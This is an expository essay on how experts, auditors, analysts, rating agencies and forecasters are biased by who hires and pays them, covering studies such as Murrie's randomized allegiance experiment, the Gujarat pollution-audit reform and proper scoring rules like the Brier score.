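In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), the law professor Christopher Robertson explains that lawyers can usually predict an expert's opinion from his past cases, his publications and even where he advertises, which helps them choose whom to hire. Among doctors who often testified about brain injuries at birth, only 21% split their work roughly evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Suppose ten psychologists would honestly score the same man at 14, 16, 18 and so on up to 32. If the prosecutor hires the highest scorer and the defense hires the lowest, the jury will see an 18-point gap even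 though neither expert has changed his opinion. The jury also can't tell how common each view is, because it hears one doctor on each side even if nine out of ten would blame the surgeon.

Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practiced where the death penalty was legal. In death penalty cases, 140 said they would work for either side or the court. Another 18 would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. None would work for the prosecution but not the defense.

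The Texas scores may also differ partly because of how officials selected cases for trial. The state's psychologists examined offenders first, and officials used their reports to choose whom to prosecute. Some men probably went to trial partly because a psychologist happened to score them too high. A second psychologist would tend to give those men lower scores even if he didn't favor the side that hired him.

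### Assigning experts to a side at random

To rule out these explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to a side in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99R, a more structured test of the risk that a sex offender will offend again. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up. In return, they agreed to score offenders' files for what they thought was a government client, at $100 a file.

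Three weeks later, 108 of them returned. Each spent 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the defense and the other half the prosecution. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) quotes from his scripts, which were only mildly partisan. As a defense lawyer, he said that not every sex offender "really poses a high risk of reoffending." As a prosecutor, he said that the men his office took to trial were more likely than other sex offenders to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow.

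The experts then scored copies of the same four files from real cases. Three files were the main test. The fourth described a man with very few psychopathic traits, which left little room to score him lower. Four experts guessed that the job was fake, and the researchers discarded their data.

In each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defense's experts. The largest effect size in the study was a gap of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. With that gap, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the man higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

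The bias was weaker on the Static-99R, where the difference between the sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. The PCL-R leaves more to judgment. An expert has to decide, for example, whether a man is glib or superficially charming, and can settle his doubts in his employer's favor without noticing. That is harder to do on the Static-99R, which involves counting convictions.

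The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as if they were meeting in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the man more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. But that benchmark assumes that experts differ only by the test's usual margin of error, and these experts disagreed widely even with others on their own side. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defense's from about 17 to 34. If a three-point gap equals 0.85 standard deviations, the prosecution's expert would score the man more than six points higher in about 11% of pairs with no bias at all. Allegiance therefore explains a good part of the 29%, but less than the 3% benchmark suggests.

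This variation among experts also makes selection more worrying, because a lawyer who could choose among them would gain much more by picking a favorable one than from a three-point drift.

### Biased but sincere

Many experts showed no sign of bias, and the researchers could not find out what set the others apart. Experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not explain the difference, and neither did a few extreme scorers. The researchers' project report, on the grants website Grantome, describes two follow-up surveys in which all the participants who replied agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, though most thought they were fairly free of it themselves. Psychologists in public service suspected those in private practice of it, and older psychologists suspected younger ones.

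The experts therefore seem to have been sincere, like the financial advisors who bought expensive funds for themselves. They knew which side had hired them before they opened a file, so they could lean toward it while forming their opinions.

The experiment does not show why the experts favored their side. They all earned the same fee whatever scores they gave, so their only financial reason to favor a side was the hint of future work. Loyalty to a team may have mattered as much. The lawyer's remarks may also have influenced experts who took them as information about the offenders. Murrie and colleagues expect more allegiance in real cases, where experts may work with a lawyer for months and gather their own evidence. But experts in real cases also know that an opposing lawyer may question them about every score.

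### Later studies

Allegiance can also affect how an expert presents a score. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they reported Static-99R results depended on which side they usually worked for. The same score can sound more or less alarming depending on which group of past offenders the expert compares the man with. But because the evaluators had already chosen their work, the survey cannot separate the effect of allegiance from that of selection. The same is true of two Canadian studies of real cases, which found similar differences in PCL-R scores between experts for the prosecution, the defense and the court.

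Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter randomly assigned 100 experts on children's testimony to a side in a simulated abuse case and asked them to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl. Some read an interview full of leading questions, and others read a better one. Experts for the two sides planned to emphasize different points only when the interview was fairly good. Even then, they did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the child was or how well the police had questioned her. When the interview was plainly bad, experts for both sides focused on its faults. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, has a title that reverses this result.

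Attempts to reproduce allegiance in judgments of witnesses have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that one team produced it by giving participants one-sided letters from the defense or the prosecution, but a second team using the same materials did not. Otzipka and Volbert then tested 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each read an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse on behalf of the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the allegation was to be true. The defense's experts averaged about 20 and the alleged victim's about 27, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The defense's experts also relied more on evidence against the child's statement, but that result barely reached significance.

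The study is weak evidence either for or against allegiance. It was smaller than planned, more than half of the participants were still students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. The pay was a voucher for €5 or €7.

Otzipka and Volbert also tested a way to reduce the bias. Half of the participants had to list the evidence in a table, mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. This did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they emphasized. In the earlier experiments that did produce allegiance, telling participants to consider both sides did not reduce it either. Asking experts to be careful may not help much if they don't notice that they are leaning, so most proposed remedies change who hires them or what they know about their employer.

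### Experts appointed by the court

The simplest remedy is for the judge to appoint an expert who works for neither side. American judges can do this, and reformers have often urged them to, but Robertson (2010), in *Blind Expertise*, reports that the idea has never caught on. Appointing an expert means taking over a job that American procedure leaves to the parties. Robertson also thinks it is legitimate to worry that a single expert may be wrong and that jurors may believe him because the judge chose him.

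The wide scatter of PCL-R scores supports this worry. A court-appointed expert has no employer to please, which should remove the three-point lean, but the score he gives could still fall almost anywhere between 12 and 35. Averaging the scores of four such experts would halve the random part of the error but cost four times as much. Even a neutral panel in a death penalty case could be unrepresentative, because a judge can't appoint psychologists who refuse such cases. In Neal's survey, the 42 psychologists who refused all death penalty cases opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who accepted work from anyone.

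### Experts who testify together

Australian courts often hear opposing experts at the same time, which lawyers call "hot tubbing." The experts discuss the case, write down where they agree and disagree, and then answer questions together. An expert might be less willing to exaggerate in front of a colleague who can spot it. In surveys cited by the National Law Review, 95% of Australian judges were satisfied with the practice. The United States Tax Court has also used it several times and found it helpful in technical cases about new industries, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Expert “Hot Tubbing” in the Tax Court*.

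However, judges may like the procedure because it makes disagreements easier to follow, even if the experts are as biased as before. In *Testing the waters*, Jennifer Perillo, Anthony Perillo and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation in which clinicians and doctoral students judged whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Those who wrote a joint report and testified together were no less partisan than those who worked separately, and their views did not move closer together as the case went on. Only 48 of the original 93 participants stayed through the testimony, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

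The two sides in this simulation differed by 1.87 standard deviations, more than twice the largest gap in Murrie's experiment. Perillo and colleagues had matched participants to the side they already favored, as a lawyer would, so the gap reflects both selection and any allegiance that followed. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but selection probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies, and putting experts in the same room does not change how lawyers choose them.

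### Experts who do not know who is paying

Robertson's own proposal addresses both selection and allegiance. Suppose a patient is suing her surgeon. She pays an intermediary, who picks a qualified doctor, perhaps at random from an approved list, and asks for an opinion without revealing which side wants it. If the doctor thinks the surgeon did nothing wrong, the patient can keep the opinion secret and hire an ordinary expert or settle. If the doctor finds negligence, she can tell the jury that he did not know which side was paying. But she must then disclose every other blinded opinion she has bought on the question, so she gains little by asking one doctor after another until somebody agrees with her.

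If both sides use the procedure, they also check each other. Suppose that blinded doctors are wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. A single court-appointed doctor would mislead the jury in 10% of cases. With one blinded doctor for each side, the party in the wrong would have the only favorable opinion when both doctors are mistaken, which happens in 1% of cases. In another 18%, both parties or neither would have a favorable opinion, and the jury would have to decide on other grounds. The advantage shrinks if doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

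Parties will pay for a blinded expert, who doesn't know which side is hiring, only if it helps them win. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert for the patient doubled the odds of that verdict, and one for the doctor halved them, which would mean about 63% and 30% of jurors. Blinded experts also raised or lowered damages by more than $100,000, depending on which side they testified for. In a later study, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, blinded experts also seemed more credible to mock jurors who deliberated as a group.

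These studies measured how much jurors trusted blinded experts, not how accurate the experts were. Murrie's experiment is indirect evidence that blinded experts would be more accurate, because they could not lean toward the side that hired them without knowing which side it was. Murrie's institute at the University of Virginia now offers blind evaluations and joint ones, in which both lawyers send questions to the same evaluator. *Innovative Referral Strategies*, the institute's page on these services, notes that blinding does not suit every case. One exception is a search for reasons to spare a defendant from execution, presumably because only the defense would ask for it.

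### The case for partisan experts

Defenders of the present system argue that each side's expert has a reason to look for mistakes that a neutral expert might never check for, and that cross-examination exposes them. Economists similarly argue that opposing advocates search harder than a neutral investigator. But the defenders' argument also requires jurors to recognize a good criticism. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) tested this in an experiment and found that hearing competing experts did not, by itself, help unsophisticated people decide as well as sophisticated ones. Other work by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in sex offender cases also discount the two sides unequally, doubting the defense's experts more than the state's.

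Diamond and Lempert (2025), in *How Experts View the Legal System's Use of Scientific Evidence*, found that 60% of the scientists and engineers they surveyed through a large scientific association thought the legal system at least somewhat successful in dealing with science. Among professional expert witnesses, most of whom earned at least half their income from consulting, the figure was 79%. Both groups rated the lawyer who had hired them above 4 out of 5 and the opposing expert at about 2.6, as one would expect if people notice partisanship mainly in others. They rated their own cross-examination at about 3.

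Diamond and Lempert also cite an older survey of 85 expert witnesses, in which 57% said lawyers urged their experts to be less tentative and 77% said lawyers manipulated them to play down unfavorable testimony. Cross-examination therefore has to undo some distortion that the adversarial system creates. In a survey of 42 antitrust economists, two-thirds wanted judges to have an independent expert in addition to the parties' own.

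Partisan experts are hardest to replace when a whole field is wrong. Courts long accepted testimony from dentists who matched bite marks on a victim's body to a suspect's teeth. DNA evidence has since cleared defendants in at least 24 cases where prosecutors had used bite marks against them. A neutral dentist appointed by the judge, or one who didn't know which side had hired him, would probably have endorsed the method if he shared his field's confidence in it. Only the defense had a strong reason to look for an expert who would challenge it.

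## Are auditors, analysts and consultants more accurate when the client does not choose and pay them?

An auditor usually has no opponent looking for his mistakes, as a partisan expert in court does. The company he examines chooses and pays him, and a regulator or an investor relies on his report. Credit rating agencies, many stock analysts and some pay consultants also depend on income from the companies they judge. An obvious remedy is to have somebody else choose and pay them. Researchers tested a version of this in a large experiment on pollution audits in India.

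### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules include some safeguards. For example, an audit firm may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

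*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit system unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but taking and analyzing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

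With the regulator's help, the researchers tried a different system in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
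- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

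With a 20% chance of a back-check on each visit, an auditor who invented his readings on ten visits would have had about a 90% chance of being back-checked at least once. The researchers scored accuracy by averaging the gaps between an auditor's readings and the back-checks across nine pollutants, so ordinary day-to-day changes in pollution tended to cancel out. In principle, an auditor could also have offset an understated reading with an overstated one.

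### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system. They had not told the auditors that this might happen, and the results did not affect anyone's pay.

The results were most striking for suspended particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were just under it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. In the back-checks, only 41% were within the limit and 19% were just under it.

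The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to make it look dirtier, but auditors could save money by writing down a figure slightly below the limit instead of measuring. Many therefore seem not to have known whether their reports were true. They resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care how things are, except that they did care about keeping the reported figures under the limit.

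The table shows approximate results for all pollutants together.

| Share of readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%, but some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while back-checks found only 14% there.

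### The same auditors under both systems

The reform changed how the same audit firms reported, so more honest auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the result. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second audited plants in both systems at once, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the reformed system, compared with a difference of 15 points for all auditors together.

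The comparison also makes it unlikely that higher fees improved the audits just by giving firms more money, since a firm could have spent that money at all its plants. A firm may have sent its more careful staff to the reformed audits, but that would still have been a choice about where to be careful. In a stricter comparison that also takes the back-checks into account, the difference for these firms is in the same direction but is not statistically significant.

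The Canadian financial advisors who bought expensive funds for themselves would probably have given much the same advice if they had been paid differently. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, already knew how to measure pollution and only needed a reason to do it. They began reporting higher readings as soon as the experiment started.

### Would independence have been enough?

Random assignment and a flat fee made the auditors largely disinterested, since a plant could no longer reward a favorable report with more work. But auditors in the reformed system also always faced back-checks. The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show that independence alone would have worked.

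There is good reason to doubt that disinterest alone would have made the auditors accurate. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees ($520) per plant to an auditor's costs. If nobody had checked his readings, a disinterested auditor could have invented them and kept the money. The plant might also have bribed him, which would have given him a financial interest in the result again.

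The other parts would probably also have been weak on their own. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those auditors would have weighed the risk of failing a back-check against the work they could win by being known as lenient. Higher fees without any checks would have given auditors no reason to do better work.

The effect of the bonus is easier to separate from the effects of the other reforms because the bonus began only in the second year. In the ordinary system, reported pollution stayed roughly level for two years. In the reformed system, it started higher and fell during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by 0.257 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the ordinary system, then started falling again. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of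 water pollution, a jump of that size would be about 52 milligrams per liter, when the legal limit was 30.

This suggests that a bonus for accuracy made auditors more truthful even after they had become independent. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Over the same period, the number of audit firms in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27, and the researchers used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would measure accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from the new firms or this feedback.

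The bonus also looks too small to have worked by itself. The highest and lowest pay differed by 17,500 rupees per audit, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by skipping the work. Auditors probably also worried about losing future assignments or their certificates. There is tentative evidence that the back-checks had a separate effect, because firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check at one of them.

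### Cleaner factories

Plants in the reformed system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

This pattern matches the way the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore posed the greatest risk to the worst polluters. Plants would have had little reason to respond to more accurate reports if the regulator had ignored them.

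The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They preferred to leave these readings uncapped because other evidence, including the plants' past violations, indicated that they were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

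Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit organization that supported the study. The two-year experiment was too short to show whether audits would stay accurate once plants and auditors had more time to find ways to bribe the people doing the checks. The method suits pollution audits unusually well because a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney ten days later. Financial auditors need time to learn a company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

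### Independent stock analysts

A second analyst cannot back-check a stock recommendation in the same way, because it concerns the future. Analysts at investment banks have a conflict of interest, because their employers earn fees by helping companies issue shares, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to sell its shares. Independent research firms do no investment banking, but some are also brokers, which gives them a reason to encourage trading.

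Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, examined recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 points a year, after adjusting for the returns investors would normally expect. But the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations were better than the independent firms' by about 4.5 points a year.

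The banks' "buy" recommendations did especially badly after the technology-heavy NASDAQ market peaked in March 2000, and worst of all for companies that had recently issued shares. Barber and colleagues conclude that banks were reluctant to downgrade companies whose prospects had worsened. While prices were rising, "buy" was often good advice, so the conflict of interest did less harm. Barber cautions in UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* that the study covered a short period and that later results would depend on regulation.

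Reluctance to downgrade could explain both results, even if the two groups were equally skilled. Suppose two analysts follow the same 100 stocks, half of which will do well. The independent analyst says "buy" about the 50 she likes and "sell" about the 50 she doubts, and 70% of her calls in each group are right. The bank's analyst has the same opinions but says "sell" only about the 25 stocks she doubts most, of which 22 do badly, and "buy" about the other 75.

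The bank analyst's "sell" recommendations are then right 88% of the time, compared with 70% for the independent analyst's. But only 47 of the bank analyst's 75 "buy" recommendations, or about 63%, do well. Her "sell" is more useful because she says it only when the evidence is strong enough to overcome her side stake, just as the tenant's business partner was more believable when he said that the rent had not been paid.

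### Why the banks' earnings forecasts were better

Studies of earnings forecasts seem to contradict this result. Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008), in *Do Non-Investment Bank Analysts Make Better Earnings Forecasts?*, found that analysts at investment banks predicted companies' earnings more accurately and less optimistically than other analysts. Among the banks' analysts, those whose employer had an investment-banking relationship with the company were more accurate than those whose employer did not.

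Jacob and colleagues found that the banks' better analysts and greater resources explained some of their advantage, but not all of it. They also found signs that a banking relationship gave analysts better information about the company. Such a relationship can therefore make an analyst better informed, but also give her a reason to flatter the company.

The type of advice also matters. A company announces its earnings on a known date, and anyone can then compare them with the forecast. A "buy" recommendation has no such date and no agreed test of whether it was right. Executives may also prefer low earnings forecasts, because beating a forecast looks good and missing one is embarrassing. An analyst could please them by recommending the stock while predicting earnings that the company will easily beat, so a cautious forecast is not strong evidence that the analyst is impartial.

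*Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* (Allee, Erickson and colleagues, 2017) gives figures from 2010 to 2015, mainly on price targets, which are predictions of what a share will be worth, usually in a year.

| | Independent analysts | Investment-bank analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price implied by the typical target | 5.5% | 11.0% |
| Targets that the share price reached within a year | 74% | 70% |
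| Typical error in yearly earnings forecasts, as a share of the stock price | 0.58% | 0.51% |

The last row means that for a $50 share, the typical (median) independent analyst missed earnings per share by 29 cents and the typical bank analyst by about 26 cents. The banks' small advantage disappears if one compares average errors instead. The second row is weak evidence of skill, since a share is more likely to reach a low target than a high one. When Allee and colleagues measured how far the price was from the target after a year, the independent analysts were less accurate.

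The independent analysts had less experience, worked for smaller firms and followed fewer companies. After Allee and colleagues adjusted for these and similar differences, the independent analysts' price targets were no longer less accurate, but they were still less optimistic. Independence seems to have reduced bias, while experience and wider coverage improved accuracy. Investors would ideally want experienced analysts whose employers have no banking business to protect, but banks may be better able to afford experienced analysts.

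### Paying for independent research

In 2003, American regulators tried to increase the supply of independent research. Under the Global Settlement, ten large investment banks paid nearly $1.5 billion, including $432.5 million to give their customers independent research for five years. Allee and colleagues cite work by Buslepp, Casey and Huston, who found that independent analysts funded by the settlement made worse recommendations than either independent analysts without that funding or analysts who were not independent.

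One possible reason is that the funded firms had a guaranteed buyer and less need to impress investors. The settlement resembled the flat fee in Gujarat, but without bonuses for accuracy. Weaker research firms may also have been more eager for the money, so the comparison does not show that the funding made anyone's work worse.

Independent analysts can still be useful if they make other analysts more careful. Gu and Xue found in *The superiority and disciplining role of independent analysts* (2008) that other analysts' earnings forecasts were more accurate and less biased when an independent analyst followed the same company, even though the independent analysts' own forecasts were less accurate. Investors can compare the forecasts, which makes an inflated one easier to notice.

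Lys and Sunder (2008), in *Endogenous Entry/Exit as an Alternative Explanation for the Disciplining Role of Independent Analysts*, argue that the result more likely reflects when independent analysts start and stop following a company. For example, if they tend to follow companies whose earnings are easier to predict, everyone's forecasts will look better for the companies they follow.

Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017) found better evidence that competition helps. They studied Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. After the site added a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for that company became less biased relative to their forecasts for similar companies. Bias fell more where few analysts had competed before and where the Estimize forecasts were more accurate. But the analysts' longer-term forecasts and recommendations did not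 become less biased. Competition seems to have reduced bias only in the kind of forecast that Estimize also collected.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They can charge the investors who use the ratings or the companies that issue the bonds. A high rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, so an agency that charges companies has a reason to rate them generously.

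*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a period when the two best-known rating agencies were paid by different parties. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard and Poor's charged investors until 1974. Between those years, investors could compare ratings of the same bond from an agency paid by its issuer and an agency paid by investors.

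While Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and Standard and Poor's did not, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings. After it began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, because both agencies were rating the same bonds. Standard and Poor's ratings rose only for bonds that created a larger conflict of interest, either because the agency could expect higher fees or because the borrower was less creditworthy.

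This is strong evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, but weaker evidence about which ratings were more accurate, because Standard and Poor's might have been too strict before 1974. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence on accuracy from Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams that assessed complex bundles of debt at one agency. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and disagreements between them predicted later downgrades.

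An agency paid by investors also has a reason to be generous if those investors use its ratings to satisfy a regulator. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors, such as insurance companies, have to hold more capital in reserve if they own bonds with low ratings, so they may want a high rating for a risky bond even though they would lose money if the borrower failed to repay.

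### Consultants on executive pay

A company's board often hires a consultant to advise it on the chief executive's pay. The same firm may also administer the company's pension plan or health benefits. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year for the pay advice and $2 million for the other services. If the chief executive can influence who gets the larger contract, the consultant has a good reason to recommend generous pay.

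Two studies published in 2010 reached different conclusions about whether chief executives earn more when the company's pay consultant also sells it other services. Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino, in *Executive Pay and "Independent" Compensation Consultants*, found that they did in both the United States and Canada. In Canada, chief executives also earned more when the consultant's fees for other services were large compared with its fees for pay advice.

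Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Stephen Hillegeist, in *The Incentives of Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, studied 755 American companies that used pay consultants. They did not find widespread evidence that chief executives earned more, or that their pay was less tied to performance, when the consultant had more to gain from selling other services.

Consultants could not be assigned at random in either study. A complicated company may buy more services and also pay its chief executive more because the job is harder, which would make an honest consultant look biased. The Canadian result is somewhat harder to explain this way, because it concerns how a consultant's fees were divided as well as whether the company bought other services. But researchers cannot check whether a salary recommendation was accurate, because there is no agreed figure for what a chief executive should earn.

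Murphy and Sandino also found, contrary to what they expected, that American chief executives earned more when the consultant worked for the board than when it worked for management. Reporting to the board should have made it easier for a consultant to recommend lower pay. Boards that already paid a lot may have been more likely to hire their own consultants, perhaps to defend themselves against criticism. Or the board itself may have wanted to pay generously, in which case a consultant eager to please it would have had no reason to object.

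## Does a stake in being right make forecasters more accurate?

Anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, whereas a company cannot check a consultant's advice on executive pay, because nobody knows what a chief executive should earn. A client can therefore give a forecaster a stake in being right, as the bonuses in Gujarat did for auditors whose readings matched the back-checks. But accuracy is hard to judge from one outcome, because good forecasts are usually probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may have judged the weather well even if the day stays dry.

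### How to score a probability

One simple scheme pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this scheme to show how payment can reward lying. Suppose the most she can earn is $100 and she believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Saying 70% earns her $70 if it rains and $30 if it does not, or $58 on average. Saying 100% earns her $100 if it rains and nothing if it does not, or $70 on average, so she does best by claiming to be certain when she is not.

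The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a better rule in 1950. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%, and

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if she says 90%.

In general, if she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected penalty is

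*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), reflects how uncertain she is, and her report doesn't affect it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest about a single forecast, but a client needs many forecasts to tell who is accurate. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever it rains, so she has a 70% chance of being ahead after one day. The honest forecaster has a 62% chance of being ahead after ten unrelated days, and about a 98% chance after 100.

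### What a side stake does to the forecast

Now suppose an umbrella shop pays the forecaster *c* times the probability of rain that she reports, and her employer charges her *w* times the Brier penalty. She expects to earn

*cr* − *w*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²].

If she raises *r* slightly, she gains at the rate *c* and loses at the rate 2*w*(*r* − *p*). She keeps raising it until the two are equal, so her best report is

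*r* = *p* + *c*/(2*w*).

If her belief is 0.7, *c* = 0.2 and *w* = 1, she reports 0.8. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 earns her 0.02 more from the shop and raises her expected penalty by 0.01.

No accuracy penalty of this kind removes the exaggeration entirely, because small lies are penalized very little. Adding the first percentage point gains her 0.002 and incurs a penalty of only 0.0001. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration, and doubling it again halves what remains. But a client who knows both *c* and *w* can correct for the exaggeration by subtracting ten points. This would not work with cheap talk, where each discount led the advisor to exaggerate more, but here the penalty stops her from doing so. The correction fails only near the top of the scale, because she cannot report more than 100% and so reports 100% for every belief of 90% or above.

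If *c* and *w* are both zero, a forecaster receives the same payment whatever she reports, so she has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a rule that always pays zero as "weakly proper", because honesty does as well as any other report. If she has already formed a belief, adding even a tiny accuracy stake makes honesty her best choice. If she has only a side stake, she reports 100% whatever she believes.

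Advisors often gain from the client's decision rather than from the number they report. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain looks too likely. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%, *w* is 1, and the kickback is worth 0.04. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% will say just over 50%, because the lie adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty. One who believes it is 20% will tell the truth, because lying would add at least 0.09. The mayor can trust a forecast of 20% or 90%, but a forecast of 51% could come from any belief between 30% and 51%.

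Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that offsets her interest, on top of an ordinary scoring rule. The mayor could pay the forecaster 0.04 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, but she has to know the size of the kickback. If the mayor knows it only roughly, she can limit the lie but generally cannot prevent it.

### Paying for research

A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts may still pay too little to make research worthwhile. Suppose an investor thinks a project has a 50% chance of success and offers an analyst $100 × (1 − Brier penalty) for a forecast. The analyst can say 50% without doing any research and collect $75. If research would move her forecast to either 10% or 90%, she would earn $91 on average, so she will do it only if it costs her less than $16.

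Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, look for the rule that gets an analyst to do the most expensive research when the investor's payment is capped. Under the rule they find, her pay depends on the outcome and on whether her forecast is above or below the starting probability, but not on how confident it is. In this example, an analyst who does not mind risk would get $100 if she says more than 50% and the project succeeds, or if she says less than 50% and it fails. Otherwise she would get nothing. Research raises her expected pay from $50 to $90, so she will do it if it costs less than $40. But she earns the same for saying 60% as for saying 90%, so the investor gets more research and a less exact forecast.

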